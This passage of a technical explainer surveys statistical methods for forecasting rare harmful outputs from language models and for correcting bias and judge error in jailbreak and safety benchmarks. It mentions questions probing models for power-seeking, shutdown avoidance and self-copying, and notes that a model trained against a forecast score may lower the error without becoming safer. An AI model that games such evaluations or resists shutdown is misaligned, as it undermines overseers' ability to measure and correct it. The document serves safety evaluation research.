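because 1 − e^−t is close to t when t is small. Taking logarithms gives

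log S(x) ≈ −x/β + μ/β − log m.

For high scores, log S falls linearly as the score ψ rises. Jones and colleagues write this as log S = aψ + b, where a is negative.

They also offer an intuition from language model training, where the logarithm of a model's average prediction error changes steadily with the logarithm of the computation used. Drawing more queries and keeping the most effective one is also a kind of search, so its results might improve in a similar way.

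Neither argument guarantees a straight line over the whole range of a forecast. For example, the maximum of many normally distributed scores also approaches a Gumbel distribution, even though log S for a normal distribution curves downwards. Whether the line is straight enough has to be tested by experiment.

The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of each of the m test queries and convert it to a score.
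2. Rank the scores and estimate that a new query has a chance of i/(m + 1) of exceeding the i-th highest.
3. Fit a line to the logarithms of these chances for the ten highest scores, using ordinary least squares.
4. Extend the line to a chance of 1/n and read off the score.

Jones and colleagues don't state the formula in step 2. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, inferred it from the points in a published graph.

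For step 4, let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds. Then log S(Q) = log(1/n), so

log(1/n) = aQ + b

−log n = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b)/a.

The forecast probability is exp(−exp(−Q)). Equation 5 in the paper by Jones and colleagues has log n − b where it should have log n + b. Schwarzer and Niekum give the formula with the correct sign.

### A worked forecast

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the elicitation probability p is 0.000001 at the top 1% and 0.0001 at the top 0.1%. Two points are enough to draw a line, although the real method uses ten. From the first point to the second, −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Equal steps in the score multiply −log p by equal factors, so each further tenfold increase in the number of queries lowers −log p by a third of its current value.

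| Queries | −log p | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 0.065 |
| 1 billion | 0.81 | 0.45 |

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of scale. The probability rose a hundredfold between the two test points, and simply continuing that trend would give a forecast of 0.01 for 10,000 queries and 1 for 100,000.

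For the same numbers, the line has a slope a of −5.68 and an intercept b of −19.5. At n = 1,000, the corrected formula gives 0.0001, as it should, but the printed one, with the wrong sign, gives 0.99. The published forecasts were too accurate to have come from the printed version, so the wrong sign is presumably a misprint.

To forecast a behaviour frequency, the forecaster picks an elicitation probability and uses the line to read off the number of queries needed to reach it. In this example, the line reaches 50% at about 2.4 billion queries, so the forecast is that about one query in 2.4 billion will have an elicitation probability above 50%. To forecast aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing elicitation probabilities at random, using the test results for most of the distribution and the line for the part beyond them.

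### How close the forecasts came

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues tried to get Claude models to reveal information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that didn't refuse harmful requests wrote 100,000 queries about each one. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. To save time, they mostly measured the probability that a model would reply with one fixed sentence containing the information, which they could calculate without generating any replies.

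They then split the queries into a test set of 100 to 1,000 queries and a separate deployment set of 10,000 to 90,000. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, which is the same as fitting a log-normal distribution to −log p. This baseline extrapolates from typical queries instead of the most dangerous ones.

| Forecast | Mean error, straight line | Mean error, log-normal baseline |
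|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so a typical forecast of worst-query risk was wrong by a factor of about 50 with the straight line and about 250 with the baseline. The straight line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. An underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

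Although the average error was a factor of 50, 72% of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. A developer would usually get a useful forecast but occasionally a wildly wrong one, and the method gives no margin of error to tell them apart.

The size of the test set made a large difference. With 100 test queries and 10,000 deployment queries, the straight line did no better than the baseline (an error of 2.15 against 2.10). With 1,000 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries, its error was 1.21, compared with 2.51 for the baseline. The ten highest scores out of 100 include ordinary queries from the top tenth of the distribution, which may be little help in predicting the extremes.

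A smaller experiment compared the forecast directly with the observed maximum, which is the highest elicitation probability in the test set. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether each reply contained a key term. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 for the observed maximum. When the maximum was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the forecast was off by a factor of 1.4 and the observed maximum by 5.4, and the forecast correctly exceeded 50% three times out of four. This is good evidence that a forecast can improve on the observed maximum, although the deployments were small and many of the probabilities were high enough to measure easily.

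The method also worked on behaviour that no user was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. On individual questions, the method's forecasts were off by an average of 0.06 powers of ten, half the baseline's error. On sets of ten questions, the method and the baseline did about equally well. A model's answers to invented questions may also be a poor guide to what it does as an agent.

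The forecasts also helped with choosing how to spend a fixed testing budget. To find the single most effective attack, a tester could have a cheap model write many attacks or an expensive model write fewer. Choosing by forecast gave the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

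None of these deployments was more than 1,000 times larger than its test set. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to 2.5 billion would extend the line more than a million times beyond the test, well outside the range the researchers could check.

### Ten thousand replies to the same request

Measuring the probability of one fixed sentence misses the many other ways a model can give away the same information. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead sampled whole replies and had a judge model decide which were harmful. They used 313 harmful requests from the public benchmark StrongREJECT, with no jailbreaks, and sampled 10,000 replies to each from five small open models.

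| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply at temperature zero | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B looked safe on 98.4% of the requests when it answered each one once, yet it gave a harmful reply to nearly three quarters of them sooner or later. These rises follow from small elicitation probabilities. The chance of at least one harmful reply in k independent attempts at the same request is

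1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a request has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the chance of eliciting the behaviour at least once is 1% after 100 replies, 10% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000. The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way, so a judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 would also have a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 safe replies.

Repeated sampling can change which model looks safer. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B at first, but to more of them after 1,000 replies per request. This can happen when one model fails rarely but on many requests, and the other fails more often but on few. Suppose model A has a 1% chance of giving a harmful reply on a tenth of the requests, model B has a 0.01% chance on half of them, and neither ever fails on the rest. Model A is likely to fail on more requests at first, but model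 B will eventually fail on more as sampling continues.

| Replies per request | Model A: requests with a failure | Model B: requests with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 32% |

Model B produces fewer harmful replies overall, but a patient attacker can get harmful replies from it to more kinds of request. The number of replies used for the comparison should depend on how many times someone could realistically repeat a request.

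### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 replies to every query takes too much compute for routine tests and still can't measure very rare failures. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling. They sample replies from a variant of the model that fails more often, then reweight the results to estimate how often the original model fails.

Let h(x) be 1 if reply x is harmful and 0 if it is not. If P(x) is the probability that the original model gives reply x and V(x) is the probability that the variant does, the estimate from k replies by the variant is

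p̂ = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/V(xᵢ).

The weights correct for the variant's higher failure rate. The variant produces reply x with probability V(x), so the expected value of each term is the sum over all replies of V(x) × h(x) × P(x)/V(x). V(x) cancels, which leaves the sum of P(x) × h(x), the original model's elicitation probability. The correction works only if the variant can produce every harmful reply that the original model can.

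For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the variant gives one once in 10. In 500 replies, the original model has a 95% chance of giving no harmful replies, but the variant gives about 50. If each of those 50 harmful replies is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, its weight is 0.001, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000.

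In practice the weights differ between replies, and a few large ones can dominate the estimate. It is therefore a mistake to choose the variant that fails most often if its harmful replies are unlike the original model's.

Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The reduction was larger for rarer behaviours because plain sampling already works well for common ones. Their standard of comparison, 10,000 replies from plain sampling, is itself imprecise for rare failures. If 10 of the 10,000 replies are harmful, the estimated rate is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

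The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models. Developers could still use it to estimate elicitation probabilities better for the straight-line forecast. Jones and colleagues had earlier suggested importance sampling for this purpose, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another estimation method.

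In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without using a variant. As the model writes, they periodically shift their sampling towards the unfinished replies that look most likely to end in the rare event.

### Predicting the risk of unseen paraphrases

A precise risk estimate for one wording of a request can be a poor guide to the risk of another. Angell and colleagues had Grok 3, a model from xAI, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 of the requests, and found that the probability of a harmful reply often changed by several powers of ten. For 100 requests, they then sampled 100 replies to the original and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimated risk. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the originals and 61% of the paraphrases. The share rose from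 17% to 64% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

Ordinary sampling from the original models confirmed these increases, so they weren't just chance errors in the estimates. But some may have occurred because paraphrasing changed the request. In one published example, the original request was about how to beat up a neighbour without getting caught, while the paraphrase was only about confronting him physically without detection.

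Angell and colleagues also tested whether the risk on some paraphrases predicts the worst case on others. They put a random 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases in a test set and treated the rest as the deployment. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, then

P(worst-query risk among n queries > τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If three of about 2,300 test queries exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will exceed it is about 73%. The predictions agreed well with the results for the other paraphrases.

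This test is easier than forecasting for new users because almost every request in the deployment set also appeared in the test set with different wording. Each request has 25 paraphrases, and the chance that all of them fall in the deployment set is only about 0.01%.

The calculation also gives a zero chance of exceeding any threshold above the highest elicitation probability in the test set, however many new queries there are. Yet finding no such query among the 2,300 tested is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of three in 2,300, for which the chance would again be 73%. To estimate the chance for such thresholds, a forecaster must assume a shape for the tail, such as the straight line.

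### What happens when the tail changes shape

Schwarzer and Niekum examined the errors in straight-line forecasts. Some error is unavoidable even when the tail is perfectly straight, because the ten highest scores in one test set depend on luck. Estimating the chances as i/(m + 1) also tends to make the scores rise too fast with the number of queries. In the worked example above, this bias would roughly double the forecast for 10,000 queries. It may help explain why Jones and colleagues found more overestimates than underestimates.

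If the tail curves, a straight-line forecast can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates the risk if scores level off beyond the test set and underestimates it if they rise faster than before.

The most dangerous case is a rare type of query that the test set misses. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to a type with an elicitation probability of 50%. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them, so it could produce the same line as in the worked example and a forecast worst-query risk of 0.017 for 100,000 queries. But a deployment of that size would contain about ten queries of this type, so the actual risk would be at least 0.5. Fitting the line better wouldn't help, because the ordinary queries contain no information about the rare type.

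Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the actual highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The test was hard because the forecasts used only 44 prompts, and the ten highest scores made up almost a quarter of them. Still, the forecasts erred in the dangerous direction, whereas with the synthetic queries of Jones and colleagues they had more often been too high.

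Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that the forecast becomes more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much less likely. The first attempts on toxic prompts left the models answering ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of about three, and the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. As with any training against a test score, the model may learn to reduce the forecast error without becoming safer, so they recommend checking it with other measurements.

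Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid extending a line at all. Their method tests a batch of prompts, keeps the most severe fraction, and searches near those prompts for others that are at least as severe. It then repeats the process with a higher threshold. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, three rounds reach the top 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. In general, for increasingly severe events F₁, F₂ and so on up to Fₘ,

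P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(Fₘ given Fₘ₋₁).

Each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest sample. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often prompts lead to extremely long replies, which waste computing power. They tested ten open models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed only the models' replies, not their weights.

The method has to use artificial prompts, built from random numbers using another model's vocabulary, so that it can search near a prompt and still know how probable the result is. The estimates changed considerably when the researchers changed that other model. They therefore recommend using the probabilities to compare models under one fixed distribution, and warn against reading them as forecasts of real use.

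### The same queries and users who don't adapt

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, try to approximate this by replaying past ChatGPT conversations and having the new model write the next reply. Their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release, although the way people use a model can change. These forecasts are simple rates, so they don't depend on the shape of a tail, but they can't cover failures too rare to appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, as importance sampling does.

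The forecast also assumes that users don't learn from the model's replies. In the worked example, a query with an elicitation probability of 0.017 turns up once in 100,000 independent draws. An attacker who keeps the most promising attempt and improves it could reach such a query much sooner, or find a kind of query that the test distribution doesn't contain. The worst-query risk would then be hard to predict from the number of attempts. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt. They suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, so that developers can update the forecast as users change what they ask.

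## How much of a worst score is chance or grading error

Every measured score contains some error, and an evaluator who keeps only the worst score tends to keep one that error made worse. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) entered two identical copies of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies. By chance alone, one copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Because of this variation, a developer who tests several copies and publishes only the best score will look better than one who tests a single copy, and keeping only the worst score biases the result in the other direction.

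### How picking the worst result creates a bias

Suppose a system's true failure rate is 5% under each of two conditions, and an evaluator runs 100 trials under each. The observed failure rates might be 3% and 6%, or 7% and 4%. Each condition's observed rate is 5% on average, but the higher of the two averages more than 5% because the evaluator always discards the lower one, an effect called winner's bias.

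For two observed rates a and b,

higher rate = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2.

The first part averages 5%. The second part is never negative, so the bias equals half the average gap between the two rates. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, with equal variances, this comes to

bias = √V / √(2π) ≈ 0.399 × √V,

where V is the sum of the variances of the two observed rates. Here each variance is 0.05 × 0.95/100, so √V is 3.1 percentage points and the bias is 1.2 points. The evaluator should expect a worst rate of about 6.2%.

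With 20 such conditions, the expected worst rate is about 9.4%, nearly twice the true rate. There is a 44% chance that at least one condition reaches 10%. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so 400 trials per condition would roughly halve it and give an expected worst rate of about 7%.

The bias is largest when the conditions are equally hard. If one condition had a true failure rate of 30% and the rest 5%, that condition would nearly always score worst, and the bias would almost disappear. A reader therefore can't tell how biased a worst score is from the score alone.

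An evaluator can still bound the bias. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) shows that the largest possible bias is a constant times √V, whatever the shape of the error distribution. The constant depends on the number of conditions M and on how the errors are related. The paper proves the results in the second and third rows of this table, and those in the first and fourth were already known.

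| Errors in the scores | Constant | M = 2 | M = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related in any way | √((M − 1)/M) | 0.707 | 0.975 |
| No two negatively correlated | (M − 1)/M | 0.500 | 0.950 |
| Independent | √((M − 1)/(2M)) | 0.500 | 0.689 |
| Independent, same distribution | (M − 1)/√(M(2M − 1)) | 0.408 | 0.680 |
| For comparison: independent, same normal distribution | | 0.399 | 0.418 |

In the example with 20 conditions, √V is 9.7 points, so the bound for independent errors is 6.7 points and the expected worst rate can't exceed 11.7%. The bound holds but is loose, since the actual bias is 4.4 points.

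Evaluators usually run the same test items under every condition, so an unusually hard set of items raises all the failure rates together and has little effect on which one is highest. Viakhirev and colleagues tested the effect of sharing items, using eight configurations of Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the best observed score was on average 3.1 points above the true best. When each configuration answered eight questions of its own, the excess was 18.9 points. Much of this difference comes from the amount of data, since the first design used 512 answers and the second used 64.

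More test items reduce the bias in a worst-condition score, but not in a per-item worst case. Suppose every item has a 5% chance of failing under each of 20 wordings, and the wording makes no difference. About 64% of items will then fail at least once, however many items the test has. That figure correctly describes how often 20 attempts will produce a failure, but it doesn't measure sensitivity to wording. Any envelope built from one response per item and condition has this problem, including the Systemic Risk Index. An evaluator can separate the effect of wording from chance by also running the original wording 20 times and comparing the results.

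### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to rerun the worst condition on fresh samples and report the new rate. In the example with 20 conditions, the new rate would average 5% instead of 9.4%, and the rerun would add only 5% to the number of trials. The new rate is still imprecise, because five failures in 100 trials give a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 11.3%.

An evaluator who can't run more trials can split the existing ones, using half to find the worst condition and the other half to measure it. Both steps become noisier, however, and the evaluator picks the wrong condition more often. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results, known as cross-fitting, recovers some of the lost precision.

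*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeats the split many times for developers searching for a good prompt. Its method gives more weight to prompts that score better, instead of picking one. In the main experiments, prompts that score 0.6 and 0.5 get weights of 52% and 48%. An evaluator interested in the worst condition would need weights that differ much more, or the result would be close to a plain average.

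The original worst score tends to overstate the true worst failure rate, while retesting the chosen condition on fresh samples tends to understate it. Suppose two conditions have true failure rates of 5% and 8%. With 100 trials each, the 5% condition will look worse about one time in five. The fresh estimate is right on average for whichever condition the evaluator picked, so it averages about 7.4%, while the original worst score averages about 8.4%. Picking the wrong condition can only lower the fresh estimate on average, because no condition has a true rate above the worst one. Viakhirev and colleagues prove that this error has the same upper bound as the original bias. Underestimating the failure rate is the more dangerous error in a safety test, so there is good reason to report both numbers.

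The two numbers also suit different decisions. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of experiments that compare treatments, distinguishes the true value of the selected option from the true value of the best one. Fresh samples provide the first, which is what a developer needs to know how bad one particular wording is. A regulator who wants to know how bad the worst wording is needs the second.

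Another approach estimates the bias from the existing data and subtracts it. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, do this for leaderboards, where the top score is the one that is too high:

1. Draw a random sample of tasks from the benchmark, with replacement, using fewer tasks than the full set.
2. Find the model that scores highest on this sample.
3. Subtract that model's score on the full benchmark from its score on the sample.
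4. Repeat thousands of times, average the differences, and scale the average down to the size of the full benchmark.

The samples are smaller than the full set so that the method does not count chance gaps between equally good models as real differences. On SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task software engineering test, the method lowered the top score from 79.2% to 78.3%. In 2025, 7 of the 13 new records on that test beat the previous one by less than this correction. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half the tasks of 14 benchmarks and scored them on the other half. The method reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

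The correction needs no new runs, but it can overshoot when the true differences are about as large as the noise. It also accounts only for chance in which tasks are in the benchmark, not for random variation in the models' replies or mistakes by the judge.

Shrinkage pulls every rate towards the overall average, and does so more strongly when chance could explain most of the spread. In safety testing, this can make one truly dangerous condition look mild. Shrinkage may also fail in individual cases even when it works on average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applied it to the gains that self-improving systems measured on their own selection tests. Shrinkage removed most of the average bias, but with 16 test items the bias in individual settings still ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high.

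A confidence bound shows the uncertainty in a worst score without correcting the score. Suppose 20 conditions have 100 trials each, and the worst has 9 failures. The 95% upper bound for that condition is 15%, which is also a valid 95% upper bound on the true worst rate. This is because the bound for the truly worst condition is too low at most 5% of the time, and the highest of the 20 bounds is at least as high as that one.

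A lower bound on the worst condition's true failure rate must account for the number of conditions. If all 20 have a true rate of 5%, the worst-scoring one will have ten or more failures in 100 in 44% of evaluations, and its ordinary lower bound will then be above 5%. Evaluators can fix this by using simultaneous bounds, which hold for all the conditions at once. The simplest divide the 5% chance of error equally among the 20 conditions. For nine failures in 100, this reduces the lower bound from 4.8% to 2.9%.

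No remedy is best in every case. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the uncorrected estimate did best when the options differed a lot, and cross-fitting had the least bias when they were similar.

### False alarms over many attempts

All these remedies assume that the judge is right. Fresh samples don't help if the judge makes the same mistakes on them.

False alarms add up over repeated attempts just as rare harmful replies do. If a judge wrongly flags each safe response with independent probability f, the chance of at least one false alarm in K safe responses is 1 − (1 − f)^K.

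| Share of safe responses flagged | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |

If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, and its errors are independent, it will report a successful attack on 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each, even if the model never does anything wrong. If a request draws three harmful responses, a judge that misses 16% of such responses, again independently, has only a 0.4% chance of missing all three. More attempts therefore make the worst score less likely to leave out a real failure and more likely to include a false one.

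A judge's mistakes are often correlated. Suppose the judge always flags safe responses to 1% of requests, perhaps because those requests contain alarming words, and never flags safe responses to the rest. Its average error rate is still 1%, but only 1% of requests will have a false alarm, whether the evaluator makes one attempt per request or 1,000. If the judge instead flags 10% of safe responses to a tenth of the requests and none to the rest, about 10% of requests will have a false alarm after 100 attempts each.

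Correlated errors therefore affect fewer requests than the formula predicts, but they are harder to detect. If the judge flags the same request 50 times out of 50, the result looks reliable even when all 50 flags are wrong. A second judge may not help. Two judges that each flag 1% of safe responses will both flag 0.01% of them if their errors are independent, but 1% if they make the same mistakes.

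### How often flagged responses are harmful

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels on responses produced by attacks. The researchers ran five attack methods on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public set. They used a judge called StrongREJECT to select responses that looked harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of these on a five-point scale. They then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses.

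On this subset the judges did little better than chance. Changing the threshold for a flag didn't help, because the judges' scores hardly separated the two groups. The test was harder than ordinary grading, since StrongREJECT had already removed the plain refusals that any judge would get right. But a worst score depends on flagged responses, so this kind of accuracy is the relevant one for an envelope.

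*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects an attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. If an attack has a reported success rate of 90% and 30% of its flagged responses are truly harmful, the corrected rate is 27%.

The correction can reverse a ranking. The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request, with small random spelling changes, and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. In the comparison the researchers highlight, it had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after. This is expected when false alarms build up over many attempts.

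The researchers advise collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged response has a 30% chance of being truly harmful, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is harmful is 30% for one response, 83% for five and 97% for ten. Multiplying an attack's success rate by the grader's precision would therefore understate its success if it had ten flagged responses per request.

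This advice works less well when the errors are correlated, and the same study suggests that they are. On several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When all the other judges mislabelled a response, the remaining judge was usually wrong too. Three judges with overall accuracies of 51% to 59% were right on at most 30% of these responses. For requests where the judges make the same mistakes, a person has to read the flagged responses.

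Average accuracy rises to 70% on a shorter benchmark of the 41 requests that were easiest to judge. These requests were chosen because the judges had done well on them, as measured against the same labels, so winner's bias probably makes the 70% somewhat too high.

### Grading against a reference system

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed error rates for a large safety benchmark. They sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first as written and then inside jailbreaks. The share of responses that the automated judge called unsafe rose from 11.1% to 18.7%, but these are average rates rather than worst scores.

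The judge is a group of language models that separately rate whether a response treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives usable help. It flagged 37.9% of the responses that humans labelled safe and missed 16.4% of those they labelled hazardous. The team had tuned it to miss few hazardous responses, which tends to cause more false alarms. This trade-off suits a single check but would make a per-item worst case unreliable. If false alarms occurred independently at that rate, a model that always responded safely would appear to fail 91% of requests at least once in five attempts.

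Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and agreed well on the final verdict, with a reliability of 0.88. One person labelled the remaining 819 alone, so agreement can't be measured for most of the human labels.

The error rates also can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of hazardous ones must flag at least 37.9% of any mixture of the two, but this judge flagged only 18.7% of responses under attack. Correcting the benchmark's results with these error rates would therefore give a negative number of unsafe responses. Most likely, the labelled set contained more difficult responses than the benchmark did.

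To partly address judge error, Maple and colleagues divide each model's unsafe-response rate by that of a fixed reference system scored by the same judge. The grade is "Very Good" for a ratio of at most 0.5, "Good" for one between 0.5 and 1.5, "Fair" for one from 1.5 up to 3, and "Poor" for anything higher. A model with an absolute unsafe-response rate of 0.1% or less is graded "Excellent".

Dividing a model's measured rate of unsafe responses by a reference system's rate cancels the judge's misses if the judge misses the same share of unsafe responses from both. False alarms push the ratio towards 1. Suppose 2% of the reference system's responses and 8% of the model's are unsafe, a true ratio of 4. If the judge catches all of these but also flags 10% of safe responses, the measured rates become 11.8% and 17.2%. The ratio falls to 1.46, and the model's grade changes from "Poor" to "Good".

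The method also assumes that the judge makes similar mistakes on every system. Maple and colleagues warn that the judge's errors may vary with the attack, the hazard and the system. Three of the eight models appeared safer under attack than without it, and the researchers can't yet tell whether those models recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand them, or produced responses that the judge misread.

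### Twelve prompts for the same judge

Even with the judge model fixed, the wording of its instructions can change the score. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm. The prompts differed in whether they asked the judge to check each claim in a response or give an overall verdict, and in whether they described the judge as an expert. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used each prompt to grade the same responses from six models to the 400 HarmBench requests.

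The measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a swing of 24.2 points. Most of this came from wording rather than the two planned differences, which were the prompt's structure and its description of the judge. Among prompts that matched on both, the rate still varied by up to 20.1 points. The average swing across the six models was 13.4 points, but GPT-4.1's was only 2.1.

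Copyright requests caused most of the variation. Averaged over the models, their harmful rate moved by 39.6 points between judge prompts. They made up a quarter of the test, so they alone could move the overall rate by about 10 points. The rate moved by at most 5.4 points in every other category, including 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests. The judge's instructions seem to matter most where people would also disagree about what counts as harm.

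DeepSeek V3 nearly always ranked as the least safe model and MiniMax M2 as the safest, but the order of the models between them was less stable. Zhang had no human labels, so the results don't show which judge prompt was most accurate. An evaluator who treated judge prompts as extra conditions and kept the worst score would mostly select the strictest prompt. It is better to choose one judge prompt before testing and publish its text.

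### Whether rigid scoring explains sensitivity to wording

Scoring errors can also make a system look sensitive to wording when it isn't, as happened with the scorer that read only the first character of each reply. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring errors like this cause much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, with 12 prompt templates for each, and compared two ways of scoring.

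The first way is to apply fixed rules. For multiple-choice questions, the rule compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, without using a full reply. For open questions, it extracts the answer and compares it with the expected text, so it can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. The second way is to give a language model the question, the correct answer and the reply, and ask it whether the reply matches the correct answer.

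On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% under the fixed rule, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points under that rule and half a point with the language-model judge. Rankings of the four open models also became more stable with the judge, as the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

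Fixed rules don't always make scores unstable. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the rule-based scorer could recognise equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the language-model judge's. Human graders agreed closely with the judge on the answers they checked. These results are strong evidence that rigid scoring explains much of the variation in average scores on such tests.

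The argument is weaker for the per-item worst case. The human graders checked one model's answers under all 12 templates for 50 questions from each test set. They reached the same verdict on all 12 answers for 73% of the questions. The model got the other 27% right under some templates and wrong under others, so the per-item worst case would be 27 points below the per-item best. The verdict varied for 48% of the questions on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and for 14% on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma 2's average barely moved. Hua and colleagues read these figures as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness, which is reasonable for averages but not for individual questions.

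Their remedy also isn't easy to apply to safety tests. A judge that knows the correct answer only has to compare two texts, whereas a safety judge has to decide what counts as harm.

Later studies have found sensitivity that rigid answer matching can't fully explain. For example, Romanou and colleagues found that newer commercial models switched between right and wrong answers, although some of those switches were chance. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for instability that might not show in the answer itself. They measured how combinations of words in a question affected the probability of the correct answer, then made small changes to the template, such as writing "ANSWERS" in capitals.

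Even when the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important word combinations had a clearly different effect after the change. This suggests that a stable answer can rest on an unstable calculation. Across 50 open models, sensitivity was lower in larger models, in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and when the prompt included worked examples. The measure uses probabilities, as the fixed rule for multiple-choice questions does, but a change in probability matters to a user only if it changes the reply.

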